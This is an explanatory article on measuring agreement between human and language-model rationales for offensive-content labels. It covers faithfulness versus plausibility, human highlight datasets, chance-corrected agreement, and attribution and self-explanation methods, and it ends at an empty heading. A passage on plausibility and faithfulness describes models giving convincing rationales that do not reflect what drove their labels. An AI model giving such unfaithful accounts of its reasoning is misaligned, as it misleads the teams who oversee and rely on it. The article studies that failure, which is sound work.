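# Do language models and people give the same reasons for calling text offensive? How to measure agreement between human and model rationales

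## Why the same verdict can rest on different reasons

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online service keeps, hides or removes. Software has done part of this work for years, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do a growing share. A human or machine moderator labels each post, for example as "offensive" or "not offensive". Each label should have a rationale, meaning the evidence for it, which can be particular words in the post or a reason written in sentences. Researchers have often compared labels, but comparing rationales takes more work than comparing labels and can give a quite different answer.

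Suppose a human reviewer and a language model both label this invented post from a neighbourhood forum offensive: "Another family from over there moved in. Lock up your damn bikes." The reviewer objects to the implication that immigrants steal, while the model's label depends on the word "damn". Their labels match here but would differ on other posts. If "damn" were deleted, the reviewer would still object and the model would not. If a cyclist wrote "my damn bike has another flat", only the model would flag it. Knowing the rationale as well as the label therefore helps predict how the same judge is likely to treat untested posts.

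### Offensive, toxic, hateful

Offensive language, the broadest term in this research, is anything likely to insult or upset readers, and often includes swearing. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, defined toxicity for its scoring tool Perspective API as covering comments so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that readers will probably quit the discussion. Hate speech attacks a person or group over a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

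Datasets define offensive language and related categories differently. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, count hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment all as toxicity. By their description, the collection of about 25,000 tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 sorts each tweet into hate speech, offensive language or neither, so no tweet can be labeled both hateful and offensive. A published definition can also differ from the one annotators use. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while Jigsaw's annotators could apply the label if a comment met either condition.

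The question affects people's rationales because it guides what evidence they look for. Someone deciding whether the bike post is hateful will look for a target group, while someone deciding whether it is rude may stop at "damn". Some apparent disagreement over reasons may therefore come from people answering different questions.

### What a model can offer as a reason

People give rationales either by marking words in the text (a highlight) or by writing a sentence or two of their own (a written explanation). Models can supply versions of both, and researchers can also calculate a rationale without asking the model for one.

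The calculated kind of rationale is an attribution, which gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score that estimates how much it influenced the label. Researchers compute the scores from the model's internal workings or by altering the text and measuring how the output changes. If removing "damn" lowers the model's confidence in "offensive", they credit "damn" with the difference. They usually display the scores as a heat map over the sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note but do not endorse the assumption behind heat maps that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. That assumption fits the bike post poorly, because "family", "over there" and "lock up" are harmless individually and insulting only in combination.

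A researcher can also prompt the model to justify its own label. The resulting rationale is called a self-explanation, and it can take the form of highlights if the model lists the words that make the post offensive. Atil and colleagues used similar prompts to have GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1 extract the toxic words from posts. These lists are easy to compare with human highlights, but they are generated text, and the listed words may not be the ones that led the model to its label. Highlights can also be too broad to show which words mattered, whether a person or a model makes them. In a third of the cases where human annotators in the same study marked toxic wording, they marked the entire sentence.

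Written explanations don't have that limit. The reviewer's reason, that the post implies immigrants steal, uses words that don't appear in the post. Such reasons matter most for implicit hate, which is hateful meaning conveyed by implication, stereotype or irony, without an openly abusive word. But that freedom also means a model can produce a fluent sentence about immigrants and theft whether or not that idea affected its label.

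Some moderation models output no reasons. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited several systems built specifically for moderation. Google's ShieldGemma returns a probability that a text breaks a policy, Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe-or-unsafe flag with a hazard category, and AllenAI's WildGuard returns yes-or-no flags. Researchers can get a rationale from such systems only through attribution.

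### Plausibility and faithfulness

Drawing on earlier work, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished a rationale's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the label. Researchers had often conflated the two. Studies that have human rationales measure plausibility by how closely the model's rationale matches the one people gave.

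Either quality can occur without the other, so four combinations are possible. The bike post can illustrate all four. The human reviewer's reason is the standard for plausibility.

| What drove the model's label | Rationale the model gave | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hint that immigrants steal | "It implies that immigrants steal" | Yes | Yes |
| The word "damn" | "It implies that immigrants steal" | Yes | No |
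| The word "damn" | "It contains a swear word" | No | Yes |
| The word "damn" | "It insults cyclists" | No | No |

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a rationale that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In moderation, the harm would be harder to notice. If a model relies on swear words but gives rationales such as "it implies that immigrants steal", the team using it will conclude that it can detect insinuation, and will discover the mistake only when users stop swearing.

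"It contains a swear word" would score badly against the reviewer's reason, but it would be the most useful of the bad answers to an engineer because it is true and shows what to fix. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the wrong evidence or relied on sound evidence and gave a misleading account of it.

Asking people to rate an explanation's faithfulness does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell whether an explanation reflected the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings and comparisons with human-written answers both measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat map highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer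 is wrong. People who see the maps make better decisions because sensible-looking maps accompany correct answers, but the maps have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, since an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was right. This is a good argument against training models to sound persuasive, but a weaker one against measuring plausibility, because a platform has its own reasons to want a model that flags text on the same grounds as its reviewers.

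Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to misdescribe the model on some inputs. They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the graded view.

### What agreement on labels leaves open

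Models can do well at matching human labels. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same questions that human annotators had answered. Their paper, *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025, covers five English datasets, three about offensiveness and two about hate speech, with a total of 219,359 annotations. They averaged and rounded the human ratings for each post, then correlated the results with each model's ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

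For comparison, the researchers also correlated each human annotator with the average of the other annotators. The models beat that figure in three of the datasets and came close in the other two, a strong result for small, cheap models from 2024.

None of this concerns the reasons behind the ratings. The prompt told the models to give a rating first and then "provide a concise explanation for your rating", but Alipour and colleagues extracted the rating automatically and left the explanation out of the comparison.

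A high correlation between human and model ratings can't replace a comparison of their reasons. The correlation rises whenever people and the model give high ratings to the same posts. Posts that insult a group often contain abusive words too, so a model that responds to those words will often agree with a person who reads for meaning. They disagree when a post has the insult without the words, or the words without the insult. Hartmann and colleagues collect failures of this kind for Perspective API, which systematically missed implicit hate and over-flagged reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use to express pride or closeness. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity.

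Measured agreement also depends on whose labels serve as the standard. Alipour and colleagues found that the models matched individual annotators less often on posts the annotators disagreed about. The models' correlations with Black annotators' ratings were also consistently lower than those with White annotators' ratings.

Models can also give similar-looking reasons for different labels. Chance and Chang gave models 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, and asked whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory and why. They compared the models' explanations using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Every pair of models averaged above 0.9 out of 1, even though their labels often differed. Scores that high may mostly reflect the models using the same phrases to discuss slurs.

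### From scores to written policies

Perspective API, the leading moderation tool for most of the past decade, gave no reasons that anyone could compare. Jigsaw launched it in 2017. It took a short text and returned a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with similar scores for attributes such as insult and threat. It was free and fast. Hartmann and colleagues report that it received 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It scored each text without information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, and the score didn't measure how severe a comment was or what share of people would object to it. To find out why a comment had scored 0.9, a moderator could do little more than change the wording and try again.

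According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

Newer moderation systems can work from a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this approach with a traditional classifier, which learns from thousands of examples labelled by people under a policy. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rule from the labels. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as text, together with the post, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A platform that changes its rules can edit the document instead of retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every post takes a lot of computing.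 It therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content its internal version of the tool will assess.

Large platforms are also using language models for more decisions. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. People will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the tools Meta is testing use large language models. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the Financial Times, such models have already replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta wants them to handle nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

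In *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), Meta employees complain that the automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. A company spokesperson replies that in tests the newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average. Both could be right, because an average error rate measures verdicts and can fall even if the remaining errors are concentrated in posts where the reasons for a verdict are subtle.

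Users will see more of the reasons behind moderation decisions. Meta says its new support assistant will make it easier for people to find out why the company took their content down, and some laws now require platforms to give reasons. OpenAI presents the model's written reasoning as something developers can review to understand how it reaches its decisions. This is true only if the written reasoning is faithful to how the model decides, which needs to be tested.

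Chance and Chang's audit gives some reason for caution, although it mostly covered 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and did not include gpt-oss-safeguard. When they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions did. Some models' decisions moved closer to the judgment of community members, while those of Llama 3 and WildChat generally got worse. The models used vocabulary from the definitions in their explanations whichever label they chose. For example, "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in their explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

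## Collecting human rationales and measuring how far people agree

Before researchers can compare a model's rationales with people's, they have to collect people's, and what they get depends heavily on how they ask. Four datasets of highlights cover most of the ways of asking. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2021) contains 20,148 English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) contains 10,629 English reader comments prepared for Toxic Spans, a competition in finding toxic words. HateBRXplain (2025) contains about 7,000 Brazilian Portuguese comments on politicians' Instagram posts. TRuST (Atil and colleagues) contains 11,498 texts with human labels, 5,506 of which also have highlights.

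### Who does the marking, and under what instructions

Mathew and colleagues hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a pilot, 621 people labeled 20 posts each, and the 253 who labeled accurately went on to the main task. The Toxic Spans raters also came from a crowd platform, while HateBRXplain used two experts. Atil and colleagues hired six undergraduates of Indian, Chinese and White backgrounds and trained them in three rounds, but only three were still available when the highlighting began.

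Annotators' backgrounds can affect the labels they choose. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ raters found comments from the Civil Comments dataset more toxic than raters from neither group did. That doesn't establish that these groups would mark different words in a post they all call toxic. To test this, researchers would need to check whether, among people who gave the same label, highlights overlap more within a group than between groups.

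Differences over labels can still affect highlights indirectly. The Toxic Spans comments come from the same Civil Comments collection, and each was included because a majority of at least three crowd raters had called it toxic. A comment that only members of the insulted group found toxic would probably have been excluded before anyone highlighted words in it. Atil and colleagues told their students to think as if they belonged to the target group. This costs less than recruiting from every group, but students outside the group have to guess how its members would react.

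The next choice is whether people justify their own label or somebody else's. In HateXplain, three workers labeled each post, and if most of them chose "hateful" or "offensive", two or three workers highlighted words that could justify that result. Mathew and colleagues tried to bring back the original labelers but couldn't always do so, so some workers may have had to justify a label they hadn't chosen. In Toxic Spans, raters were told that a majority had already judged the comment toxic and were asked which parts were responsible, though they could tick a box to say it wasn't toxic. The TRuST students checked each label before marking, and a label that looked wrong went to a new vote.

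If the label is fixed in advance, all annotators answer the same question, and any remaining disagreement is about evidence. But they may highlight the text that best supports the label instead of the text that bothered them, so human highlights can be unfaithful in much the same way as a model's.

Instructions also limit what people can mark. HateXplain workers marked words and phrases, averaging about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post had 23.4 tokens. TRuST students could mark individual words or the entire sentence. Their median span was one word and their longest was eleven, but these figures presumably exclude the third of cases where they marked the whole sentence. Toxic Spans raters chose how long each span should be, but if they thought the entire comment was toxic, they had to tick a box and highlight nothing. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a competing team's report,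 gives an average span of 2.29 words and a maximum of 176.

The bike post from earlier reads, "Another family from over there moved in. Lock up your damn bikes." Someone who objects to the hint that immigrants steal might mark "family", "over there" and "Lock up" under the HateXplain rules, mark everything under the TRuST rules, and tick the box in Toxic Spans. The three records would have little in common even though the person's objection was the same each time.

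### Combining several people's marks

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, note that toxicity researchers have often dealt with low agreement by taking a majority vote. For highlights, the vote happens word by word or character by character. Suppose three reviewers mark the bike post:

- Ana marks "Lock up your damn bikes".
- Ben marks "over there" and "Lock up".
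- Chloe marks "damn".

A majority vote keeps "Lock", "up" and "damn". The result is a hard rationale, in which each word is either in or out. A union keeps every word that anyone marked, so it adds "over", "there", "your" and "bikes". A soft rationale records the share of reviewers who marked each word: two thirds for "Lock", "up" and "damn", one third for "over", "there", "your" and "bikes", and zero for the rest.

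None of the three reviewers marked exactly the words that received a majority of votes. If Ana had marked only "bikes", no word would have had two votes, and the hard rationale would have been empty.

Empty rationales occur in Toxic Spans, where Pavlopoulos and colleagues kept a character only if most raters had marked it. They employed seven raters per comment, but some comments ended up with as few as two. About 6 percent of the comments outside the test set have no marked words. In the test set, "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has none either, despite an obvious insult. Pavlopoulos and colleagues suspect that the voting rule is partly responsible. An empty rationale could mean that raters chose different words, that most of them ticked the box for the whole comment, or that most thought the comment wasn't toxic. In the competition, a system that marked anything in such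 a comment scored zero for it.

With two annotators, a word that only one of them marked has exactly half the votes, so whether it counts as part of the majority rationale depends on how the researcher treats ties.

Mathew and colleagues used a soft version to train their models. They turned each person's highlights into a row of ones and zeros, averaged the rows, and rescaled the averages to sum to one. An adjustable setting controlled how strongly the weight was concentrated on the marked words.

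### Chance-corrected agreement

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement on highlights because most people leave most words unmarked. Ana and Ben highlight rather different parts of the bike post, yet they agree on 7 of its 12 words, or 58 percent, because they both mark "Lock" and "up" and both skip five others.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

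Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each person had placed their marks at random. Ana marked 5 of the 12 words and Ben marked 4, so p_e is (5/12 × 4/12) + (7/12 × 8/12), or 0.528. With p_o at 0.583, kappa is only 0.12.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between people who judged the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between judgments paired at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement. If each word is an item, Ana and Ben disagree on 5 of 12, so D_o is 0.417. Of their 24 decisions, 9 are marks and 15 are not, so two decisions drawn at random differ with probability 0.489, which is D_e. Alpha is therefore 0.15.

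Kappa in this form compares two people, while alpha works with any number of people and with missing judgments, so it suits crowdsourced data. Alpha also lets the researcher define how large each disagreement is. This is useful for highlights, because a researcher may prefer to treat each person's highlight as a single set of words and measure how much two sets differ.

Atil and colleagues did this with a distance called MASI, which Passonneau, one of the TRuST researchers, had introduced in 2006. MASI is 1 minus the product of two numbers. The first is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of words both people marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. The second is a weight, which is 1 if both people marked the same words, 2/3 if one person marked all of the other's words and more, 1/3 if they share some words but each also marked words the other didn't, and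 0 if they share none.

Ana and Ben have an IoU of 2/7 and a weight of 1/3, so their distance is 0.90. Ana and Chloe have a lower IoU, 1/5, but their weight is 2/3 because Chloe's "damn" lies inside Ana's phrase, so their distance is 0.87. Under MASI, Ana is therefore slightly closer to Chloe than to Ben. This is reasonable if Chloe marked less of the same evidence, but less reasonable if Ana was objecting to the accusation of theft and Chloe to the swearing.

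An alpha based on sets of words differs from one based on single words. Highlights from different posts usually share few words, so the set-based alpha has an expected disagreement (D_e) close to 1, and correcting for chance lowers the score only slightly.

### Agreement in the four datasets

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha for both labels and highlights in HateXplain and HateBRXplain. The table combines these figures with those from the other datasets' creators.

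| Dataset | Who highlighted | Agreement on labels | Agreement on highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 2–3 crowd workers per post | Alpha 0.46 in the original paper, 0.42 in Muscato and colleagues | Alpha 0.49 in Muscato and colleagues |
| Toxic Spans | 2–7 crowd raters per comment | Majority label fixed beforehand | Kappa 0.61 on 35 comments, above 0.55 on larger samples |
| HateBRXplain | 2 experts | Alpha 0.75 | Alpha 0.62 |
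| TRuST | 3 trained students | Alpha 0.56 | Alpha 0.55, using MASI |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the datasets, because the agreement measures and annotation setups differ. Pavlopoulos and colleagues computed kappa over characters, so long words count for more than short ones, while the TRuST figure is computed over sets. HateBRXplain has the highest alpha for highlights, but that might be because it used expert annotators, a simple choice between offensive and not offensive, or a single topic.

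People agreed less about rationales than about labels in HateBRXplain, nearly equally about both in TRuST, and slightly more about rationales in HateXplain, by Muscato and colleagues' figures. Highlighting may have been easier to agree on in HateXplain because its labelers had to choose among three categories, while its highlighters worked from a label that the vote had already settled.

Agreement can be much higher. *MUTEX* (2026), a study of toxic spans in Urdu, reports a kappa of 0.82 and an alpha of 0.81 for word-by-word marking. Its example of a toxic span is "disgusting mindset", and such openly rude wording is probably the easiest to agree on. Equally careful annotators might agree less on a dataset with more insinuation.

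#### The HateXplain figures

Later papers quote HateXplain's agreement inconsistently. Mathew and colleagues report a single alpha, 0.46, which measures agreement on labels, not on rationales. They give it directly after describing the majority vote on labels and before describing how they collected highlights. Atil and colleagues also cite it as label agreement, and *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) states that the dataset came with no agreement score for highlights.

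The 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights come from Muscato and colleagues, who don't explain how they computed either figure. Small differences in method, such as which posts to include, could explain the gap between 0.42 and 0.46.

Muscato and colleagues also measured the IoU between annotators. They report 0.35 for one dataset and 0.67 for the other, but they name HateBRXplain both times. The 0.35 almost certainly belongs to HateXplain, the English dataset, because they list it first throughout the paper and HateBRXplain has the higher alpha.

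An IoU of 0.35 is well above chance. If two people each marked 5.5 of 23.4 tokens at random, they would agree on about 1.3 of the 9.7 tokens that either marked, giving an IoU of about 0.13.

### The human agreement level as a yardstick

A model's score means little without the human agreement level, which is the score between two human annotators. A model with an IoU of 0.35 against individual HateXplain annotators would match them about as well as they match one another, but the same score on HateBRXplain would be roughly half the human level.

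Agreement between a model and people has to be measured in the same way as agreement among people. Researchers usually score a model against the majority's highlight, which leaves out words that only one person marked and so tends to be easier to match than any one person's highlight. A model could beat the human agreement level for this reason alone. Scoring the model against each annotator separately is fairer, as is scoring each annotator against the majority of the others. The second option needs at least four annotators per text for a proper vote among the remaining three, which is more than HateXplain, HateBRXplain or TRuST has.

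Researchers could skip human highlights and ask people to rate the model's highlights instead, but the raters may disagree too. Muscato and colleagues showed 40 HateXplain posts, each with a model's label and highlighted words, to five people of varied age, gender and nationality. They deliberately chose a mix of right and wrong labels and right and wrong highlights. The participants scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on plausibility, faithfulness, and how clear and useful it was.

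Muscato and colleagues found low agreement overall and gave two posts as examples. One openly insults Muslims, and the model highlighted words including "dog" and "terrorist". Four people rated its highlights 4 for plausibility and one rated them 3. The other post jokes that girls are joining the Boy Scouts "so they can bring them sandwiches like real women". The model highlighted "joining", "boyscouts", "better", "be", "bring", "real" and "women". Two people rated these highlights 4, and the others rated them 3, 2 and 1.

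The highlights leave out "sandwiches", the word that conveys most of the stereotype. A rater who sees "real women" as the core of the insult may accept them, but one who looks for the kitchen joke won't. We can't tell from two posts how common such disagreements are, but this one is typical of implicit hate, where people have to decide which harmless words make the post offensive. The faithfulness ratings deserve less weight because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't see from a highlight what drove the model's decision.

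### Keeping the variation or voting it away

Muscato and colleagues argue that annotators' disagreement should be kept, because imposing the majority's view risks silencing the people best placed to notice subtle harm. One of their examples from HateXplain is a post attacking supporters of immigration, which two annotators called hate speech and a third called offensive. The third annotator marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees", and the other two marked none of these words.

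The two annotators who chose "hate speech" had an IoU of 0.83 with each other. The third annotator's IoU with them was 0.56 and 0.44. A majority vote keeps six words, exactly those that one of the "hate speech" annotators marked. It drops "idiot", the word that may well have led the third annotator to see the text as an insult rather than hatred. A soft rationale would keep "idiot" with a weight of one third.

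The main objection to soft rationales is that they would give an accidental mark the same weight as a real difference in perspective. Teams that examined the Toxic Spans data found toxic words that raters had missed and harmless words they had marked. They also found words marked in one place and ignored in another within the same comment, which is hard to see as a difference in perspective. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* describes bad marks as uncommon but a real obstacle to training a model. Muscato and colleagues accept that some variation comes from mistakes, unreliable annotators or a poor annotation scheme.

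But this objection supports majority voting less than it seems to, because the errors in Toxic Spans were still in the final data after the vote. With two or three raters, two careless ones can outvote a careful one. Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommend more annotators per post, which would help under either approach. Voting would remove more mistakes, and a soft rationale could distinguish a word that one person in ten marked from a word that four in ten did.

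Muscato and colleagues also tested whether models learn better from soft rationales than from hard ones. They trained small classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, to direct their attention to the words people had marked. On HateXplain, the best soft version matched the words most annotators marked slightly better than the hard version, with a token F1 of 0.68 against 0.65. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agree more, the hard version was clearly better, at 0.75 against 0.66. This pattern would make sense if soft rationales help mainly where people disagree. But the results are weak evidence that the models learned anything about human variation, because each comes from a single random seed, and on HateXplain a model trained on randomly sampled words got the highest IoU-based score.

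The choice depends partly on what the highlights are for. An engineer checking whether a model notices slurs can use the majority's marks, since most people will mark a slur. For a post like the Boy Scouts joke, the majority's marks may be a mix of words that no one would defend as a rationale, so a soft rationale or the separate highlights would be a better standard. If researchers publish each person's marks, others can use any of these standards.

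Researchers can also try to separate mistakes from considered judgments before combining annotations, by asking annotators why they marked words that no one else did. The Urdu researchers added a round of adjudication to resolve disagreements, which reduced the variation between annotators by about 15 percent. Their annotators had already agreed closely, so the effect on a dataset like HateXplain could be quite different.

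## Getting a comparable rationale from a language model

Human highlights are sets of marked words, so researchers need the model's rationale in the same form to compare the two. Attributions and self-explanations can both take that form, but they often highlight different words for the same label.

### Calculating a highlight

LIME, a method from 2016, estimates each word's influence by deleting words and recording how the output changes. For the bike post, it takes four steps:

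1. Make many copies of the post, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to "offensive".
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability by adding up one number for each word still present.

Those numbers are the attribution. If copies with "damn" average a probability of 0.8 and otherwise similar copies without it average 0.3, "damn" gets about 0.5. Formally, LIME looks for the numbers that minimise

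Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy of the post, f(z) is the model's probability, g(z) is the formula's prediction and π(z) is the weight for closeness. SHAP, a related method, also deletes groups of words but uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit among them.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when a company keeps the model's internals secret. But LIME deletes words to make its altered copies of a text, and many of the copies are ungrammatical. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad", which a model trained on ordinary sentences may handle unpredictably. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps with fluent alternatives. They tested both methods on 50 HateXplain posts that a small BERT classifier had labeled correctly, and measured how reliably each method ranked the words people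 had marked above the rest. LIME scored 0.34 and the new version scored 0.63.

Random rankings would score about 0.5, and noise alone would not push LIME so far below that. The nonsensical text that Mihaila and colleagues blame for LIME's score therefore can't be the whole explanation. A systematic fault seems more likely, such as using the scores for the wrong label.

#### Working backwards through the network

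Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output. A neural network computes in layers, and each unit in a layer combines numbers from the layer before. LRP takes the final score for "offensive" and divides it among the units that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens:

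R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

R_j is the share that unit j received, z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j, and the sum over k is the total contributed to unit j.

Suppose the score for "offensive" is 6, with 4 coming from unit A and 2 from unit B. "Damn" supplies three quarters of unit A's value and "bikes" the rest, so "damn" gets 3 and "bikes" gets 1. "Damn" and "there" contribute equally to unit B, so they get 1 each. "Damn" ends up with 4, "bikes" with 1 and "there" with 1, which add up to the original 6.

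*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a network that only adds and scales its inputs, each word's LRP score equals the drop in output from deleting that word. LRP computes these scores without a separate run for every word. But language models also multiply quantities together, and there is no obvious way to divide credit for a product. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) avoids the problem by treating some of the multiplied quantities as constants, while a later variant, AttnLRP, splits the credit equally.

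Equal splitting can give arbitrary results. You et al. illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, then 2, 3 and 4 get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The output is 24 either way, and setting any one of the three numbers to zero would reduce it to zero.

#### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers can read attention weights directly from a model, but the weights may not show which words its prediction depends on. Each weight sets how much one token draws on another. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a small change to a word's internal representation would change the output. They also found very different sets of weights that led to the same prediction. Serrano and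 Smith (2019), as summarised in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), set the highest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one, and that the alternative weights performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the matter contested and notes that most earlier tests used classifiers rather than models that generate text.

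There is a practical reason to compare human highlights with something other than attention weights, which describe only how tokens mix and leave out much of the later computation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which attention-based methods did worse than methods that divide up the output score, such as LRP.

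#### From scores to marked words

People mark whole words, but models often split words into pieces, so "servitude" may become "serv" and "itude". LRP scores can be added together, as Arras and colleagues note, so a word's score is the sum of its pieces' scores. Researchers then need a cut-off to decide which words to highlight. They commonly keep as many top-scoring words as people marked in the same text.

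### Asking the model for a highlight

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, asked models for a label and nothing else, then asked for the phrase that had most influenced it. They used separate conversations for different kinds of explanation so that one answer wouldn't affect another. A version for offensive posts could go as follows:

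1. Show the model the post and ask for the label only.
2. In the same conversation, ask it to copy out the exact words that led to that label, in order, or to return an empty list if there are none.
3. Have a program look for each item in the post, mark the tokens it covers, and record any item that doesn't appear there.

The third step is necessary because models sometimes list words that are not in the text. For this step, Randl and colleagues marked the first place a phrase occurred, which may be the wrong one if the phrase is repeated. The prompt in *LaSEr-Edit* (2024) avoids this by having the model list a repeated toxic word once for each time it appears. The program should also match whole words, or it will find "ass" inside "class".

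*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares three approaches on four tasks. The model can copy out the relevant words for a program to find, reproduce the whole text with tags around them, or give their positions as numbers. Tagging was the most robust, though copying was competitive and used fewer tokens. The paper also introduces a version of copying that restricts the model's output to stretches of the input, so it can't invent words. For offensive posts, tagging might cause more refusals, since the model has to repeat every slur in the post.

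### Choices that change the result

#### How many words

A model that marks many more words than people did will score badly even if it includes all of theirs. If people marked only "damn" in the bike post and the model listed all 12 words, it would have found their word but added 11 others.

Limiting how many words a model can mark usually raises its agreement with people. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three datasets, and telling the model how many words people had marked raised agreement in all 15 combinations. But the model wouldn't have this number for a new post, and providing it hides any disagreement about how much of the text counts as evidence, so it makes sense to report results with and without the limit.

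#### Label first or reasons first

If the model gives its label first, the reasons it writes afterwards can't have influenced that label. Reasons written first become part of the text the model uses to choose the label, and may change it. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) puts the label first.

Research on other tasks suggests that asking for reasons before the answer and asking afterwards each have advantages. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how well a second model could predict a question-answering model's answers to altered questions. Reasoning written before the original answer helped the second model much more than explanations written afterwards. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to reverse their own decision. Asking for a rationale before the edit brought their changes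 closer to the words people had marked, but made the changes less faithful to what the model relied on. Asking for reasons early can therefore increase agreement with people without making the model's account more accurate.

When comparing a model with people, it is safest to have the model follow the same order as the annotators. In HateXplain and TRuST, each text had a label before anyone marked words, so asking the model for its label first fits both datasets.

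#### Whose label, and which policy

HateXplain workers justified a majority label that wasn't always their own. Researchers can put the model in the same position by supplying the label, so that the model and the workers explain the same one. But if the model would have chosen another label, its answer isn't a self-explanation. *CANS* (2026) prompts GPT-5.6-sol to keep the supplied label even when its own judgment differs, and to select a passage whether the label is toxic or non-toxic. That may suit preparing training data, but in a comparison with people it would produce highlights for posts that the model considers harmless.

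The policy in the prompt matters too. The *LaSEr-Edit* prompt defines a toxic span and includes sarcasm when the toxicity comes mainly from tone, which a model given only the word "toxic" might overlook. Giving the model the annotators' instructions makes the comparison fairer, and a second run without them would show how much of the agreement depends on them. This is worth checking because Chance and Chang found that definitions changed models' explanations more than their decisions.

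#### Repeated runs

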